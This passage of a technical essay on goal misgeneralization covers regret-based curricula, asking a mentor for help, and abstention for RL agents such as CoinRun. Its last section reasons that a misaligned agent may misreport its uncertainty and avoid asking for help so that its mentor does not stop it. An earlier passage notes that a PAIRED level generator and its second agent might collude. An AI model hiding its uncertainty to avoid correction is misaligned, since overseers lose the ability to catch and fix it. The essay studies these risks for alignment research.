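Suppose 1% of levels are distinguishing, the store holds 100 levels, and the adversary draws 1,000 new levels each round. A competent agent that always goes to the corner has almost no regret on ordinary levels but a lot on the ten distinguishing levels in each draw, so those ten stay in the store. After ten rounds, distinguishing levels fill the store and make up nearly all of training, up from 1%. Once the agent learns to go to the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and other levels replace them in the store.

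The adversary needs to search for high regret, which is the best possible return minus the policy's return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had it search for low return instead, usually around 80% of the mazes the adversary stored were ones in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. No policy can earn anything in such a maze, so both the return and the regret are zero.

### What the guarantee assumes

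Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's highest regret on any level is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return on any mix of levels is within ε of the best possible. The policy receives a full description of the level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε on every level, and so is its average over any mix. This includes the levels the agent meets in use, however rare they were in training.

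The guarantee has four main conditions:

- The adversary finds the worst levels. If it finds only nearly the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
- Training can include the distinguishing levels. A designer might use a simulator for this.
- The reward is correct on those levels. This may fail in practice, because designers rarely check unusual cases. The weight for lava in *Inverse Reward Design* is an example.
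- The agent can tell which level it is in.

The last condition often fails for an agent that receives only images. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. It has to guess, so no policy can have a maximum regret below 0.5. A policy that also loses 0.5 on every level with a moved coin satisfies the minimax rule, although it could easily do better on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this gap to their guarantee and point to a refinement of the rule that would remove it.

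### How well regret-based training worked

They tested the idea in three grid-world games: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training distribution, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared ordinary random sampling with two adversaries. One was prioritized level replay, which follows the four steps above. The other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the stored levels.

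The adversaries estimated the best return in one of two ways. The practical way was to take the highest return any attempt at that level had ever earned. The other was to calculate the exact value with a program written for each game, which designers usually can't do. The table shows the results for random sampling and ACCEL:

| Game | Distinguishing levels that random sampling needed | ACCEL, exact best return | ACCEL, estimated best return |
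|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Worked at every proportion above zero | Worked at 1% |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at every proportion above zero | Worked at some proportions too low for random sampling |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Worked at every proportion above zero | Did worse than random sampling |

The failure in keys and chests came from the regret estimate. The distinguishing mazes had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to open all three by chance. Suppose it has never opened more than one chest in a maze where it could open three. Its highest return so far and its latest return are both about 1, so the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is about 2. The adversary then discards the maze that the agent most needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this error had an even worse effect on ACCEL than on prioritized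 level replay.

Both adversaries failed when training contained no distinguishing levels, because they had nothing to amplify. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse's starting point but never separated the cheese from the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, or make keys plentiful and chests scarce, ACCEL found distinguishing levels even when the original distribution had none. The level editor had to be able to change the feature that exposed the proxy, though the designer didn't have to know what the proxy was.

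Longer training with random sampling was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels distinguished the objectives, random sampling gradually stopped producing misgeneralization as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower proportions, even 1.5 billion steps did not match the results of most regret-based methods at 200 million. Regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because the agent also had to play extra levels to estimate regret.

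Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeated the widening-region test with the cheese near the corner in the rare distinguishing levels and in the corner in all others. Random sampling did badly at every region size. The regret-based methods did well in some cases, so an adversary can sometimes make better use of limited evidence. Agents trained with these methods still failed at some cheese positions, even when they were generally successful.

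### Why regret can't serve as an alarm

Calculating the regret of an attempt requires the true reward, which is often unavailable once the agent is in use. It also requires the best possible return for that level. The agent's own return is complete only when the attempt ends, after the agent has run past the coin. Objective disagreement doesn't need the true reward because it compares candidate objectives, but someone has to supply them.

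Even in training, the best return is hard to obtain. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret requires the optimal policy, so practical methods use approximations. One approach, PAIRED, trains a second agent and treats its return as the best possible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the level generator gains when the second agent does well, so the two might collude. The estimated regret could then be high for reasons unrelated to what the first agent has failed to learn.

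*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an argument that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare, and instead uses the agent's success rate. One such rule favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. It could select a CoinRun level in which the agent hits the coin by accident 30% of the time, but it would overlook a maze in which the mouse never reaches the cheese, even though that maze gives stronger evidence against the corner as the objective. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret as the target but finds current approximations insufficient for identifying the hardest levels, and proposes a new approximation.

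For a goal-conditioned agent, the adversary would have to choose the goal as well as the level. A robot that ignores its command has no regret for "red" in scene A but the highest possible regret for "blue" in the same scene. An adversary that changed only the scene and kept each scene's usual command would never expose this failure. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) comes closest to what is needed by extending automatic level design to pairs of a task and a level. The experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the task fixed, so their results apply to goal-conditioned agents only by inference.

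### Learning from a mentor

A designer can't prepare for every situation, so an agent may also need new evidence after training. Plaut uses a simple problem to show why trial and error isn't enough. An agent must choose between two actions. One leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a state with a reward of 0. The agent can't know which is which until it has acted, and then it can't go back.

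An agent that can ask a mentor for help does not need to guess. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives an algorithm that mostly follows a standard learning method but asks for help when the current state is unlike those it has met before. The mentor then demonstrates the right action. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of requests are both sublinear in the number of steps T, so each shrinks as a fraction of T. If requests grew as the square root of T, for example, the agent would ask on 1% of the first 10,000 steps but only 0.1% of the first million. The result holds even when mistakes are permanent and the agent can never start again.

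Regret here is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the mentor's, not the best possible reward. If the mentor also ran past the coin, the agent would learn to do the same and its regret would be zero.

The proof depends on an assumption called local generalization. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain it as follows: in state x, copying what the mentor would do in a similar state x′ is almost as good as doing what the mentor would do in x. If m(x) is the mentor's action in x and μ(x,a) is the payoff of action a there, then

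|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant that limits how fast the loss can grow with distance. The theorem for permanent mistakes also needs standard limits on how complicated the set of possible policies is.

### Testing the similarity assumption on CoinRun

Two images from CoinRun can be identical except that one has a coin just behind the agent. The mentor turns back for the coin in that image and runs right in the other. Suppose copying the wrong action loses the coin, which is worth 10, and distance is the share of pixels that differ. A coin five pixels across changes 25 of the 4,096 pixels, a distance of about 0.006. For the assumption to hold, L must be at least 10 divided by this distance, or about 1,600.

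Such a large L makes the guarantee almost useless. To be sure of losing no more than 1 point, the agent could copy the mentor's action from one image to another only if the two differed in two pixels or fewer. Nearly every new image would count as unfamiliar, so the agent would ask the mentor all the time. If it treated more distant images as similar, it would ask less often but could copy "run right" when the coin was behind it.

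Describing the state by the coin's position relative to the agent solves this problem. In that description, a coin just behind the agent is far from a coin at the end of the level. The agent would ask when it first met a coin halfway through the level, and could reuse the answer for coins in similar places.

Plaut gives a medical example of the same difficulty. On an X-ray, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would make two very different cases look alike, and a better description would distinguish them. The theory requires only that such a description exists, not that the agent knows it. However, the agent must still recognise unfamiliar states, and Plaut concedes that the algorithm needs exact distances, which is unrealistic.

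Plaut considers it an open question whether ordinary novelty detectors measure distance in a suitable way. The CoinRun results suggest that Deep SVDD does not, since its requests for help were unrelated to the appearance of the coin. In the theory's terms, its distances were small where the mentor's action changed.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either commits (follows its trained policy) or abstains (uses a safe fallback that always earns 0). Committing may earn a positive reward or a very negative one. If the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

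The model represents ordinary training conditions as a single point, where committing earns a positive reward. The further a state is from that point, the less familiar it is. The reward can't change too abruptly with distance. For example, if committing earns 1 at the familiar point and the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, committing at a distance of 3 can't cost more than 2. The agent can therefore explore nearby states at limited risk:

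1. Divide the possible states into small regions.
2. In regions close to the familiar point, commit until there is enough evidence that committing does harm there.
3. In regions too far away, always abstain.

The longer the agent will be in use, the larger the area it may explore. Liaw and Plaut prove that the regret is again sublinear compared with the best possible choices of when to commit.

In some ways, these assumptions are more demanding than requiring a mentor. Each state has to come independently from the same distribution, so the agent's actions can't affect which state it sees next. That rules out successive images from one CoinRun level, although an agent could make the choice once at the start of each level. The agent also needs to observe the reward whenever it commits, and it can't improve its trained policy.

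In ordinary CoinRun, abstaining would never help, because running past the coin and using the fallback both earn a reward of 0. In Plaut's proposed version, where the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal, abstaining could help, but only if the distance measure accounts for the coin's position. Otherwise, levels with the coin at the wall and levels with it elsewhere are grouped in the same region. The agent then learns whether running right is worthwhile on average, and either runs right in both kinds of level or abstains in both.

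Some evidence suggests that agents can abstain without becoming much less helpful. Plaut reports a 2025 experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving simulated software tools. Adding instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.03. These models received their goals as instructions, so they are closer to goal-conditioned agents than the CoinRun agents are. But the experiment did not test for goal misgeneralization, and Plaut notes that simply reminding the models about safety might have had the same effect.

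### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an agent pursues a proxy in 1% of episodes, and a detector catches 90% of those but flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 episodes, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

If every alarm leads to a request for help, the agent makes 6.5 requests for each failure it avoids. This is worthwhile if a failure is more than 6.5 times as bad as a request. If the agent abstains instead, it gives up 5.5 harmless episodes for each failure it avoids. That may be worthwhile for a surgical robot but not for one that fetches cups.

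Another drawback of asking for help is delay. Plaut suggests that the agent should do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives, so even a request for help involves some abstention. Plaut accepts that supervisors may be unable to keep up with too many agents, but argues that nobody should use agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. Commercial pressure may lead companies to use them unsupervised anyway, which is one of Plaut's reasons for studying abstention.

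The agent could ask for help less often if it learned from the answers. An answer can identify the right objective for many later levels if it comes in a situation where the candidate objectives call for different actions. A false alarm in a level with the coin at the wall provides no such information. In the CoinRun studies of when to ask, the agent did not retain the mentor's help from one episode to the next. Plaut lists learning from these demonstrations as future work and knows of no study that has tried it on goal misgeneralization.

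### Agents that would rather not ask

An agent with the wrong objective may have no reason to ask which target its designer wants. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching the right target and loses 1 for asking. If it thinks its designer is equally likely to want the coin or the wall, it expects 5 points from guessing and 9 from asking, so it asks. An agent whose objective is the wall gets 10 by going there and gains nothing from hearing that the designer wants the coin. If this agent could predict that the mentor would stop it, it would have a reason to appear certain.

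Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, but replies that asking is meant to be part of the training that gives the agent its objective, not a later check to catch an agent that is already misaligned. This training can continue after release. The designer should build the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask.

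This answers the objection only if the uncertainty lasts until the agent meets a situation that distinguishes the objectives. If the agent in the example became 95% sure that the designer wanted the wall, it would expect 9.5 points from acting alone and would stop asking, even though nothing in training had ruled out the coin. Plaut offers the theory of learning from a mentor as an example of the approach, but the algorithm there asks for help whenever a state is unfamiliar, and it has no separate objective that could discourage asking.

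The designers trained the CoinRun agents to finish the level and later added the rule for asking. The agents probably had no reason to conceal anything, but they still gave little warning before they went past the coin. A rule outside the agent, such as a deadline, doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to ask, though it may act too late.
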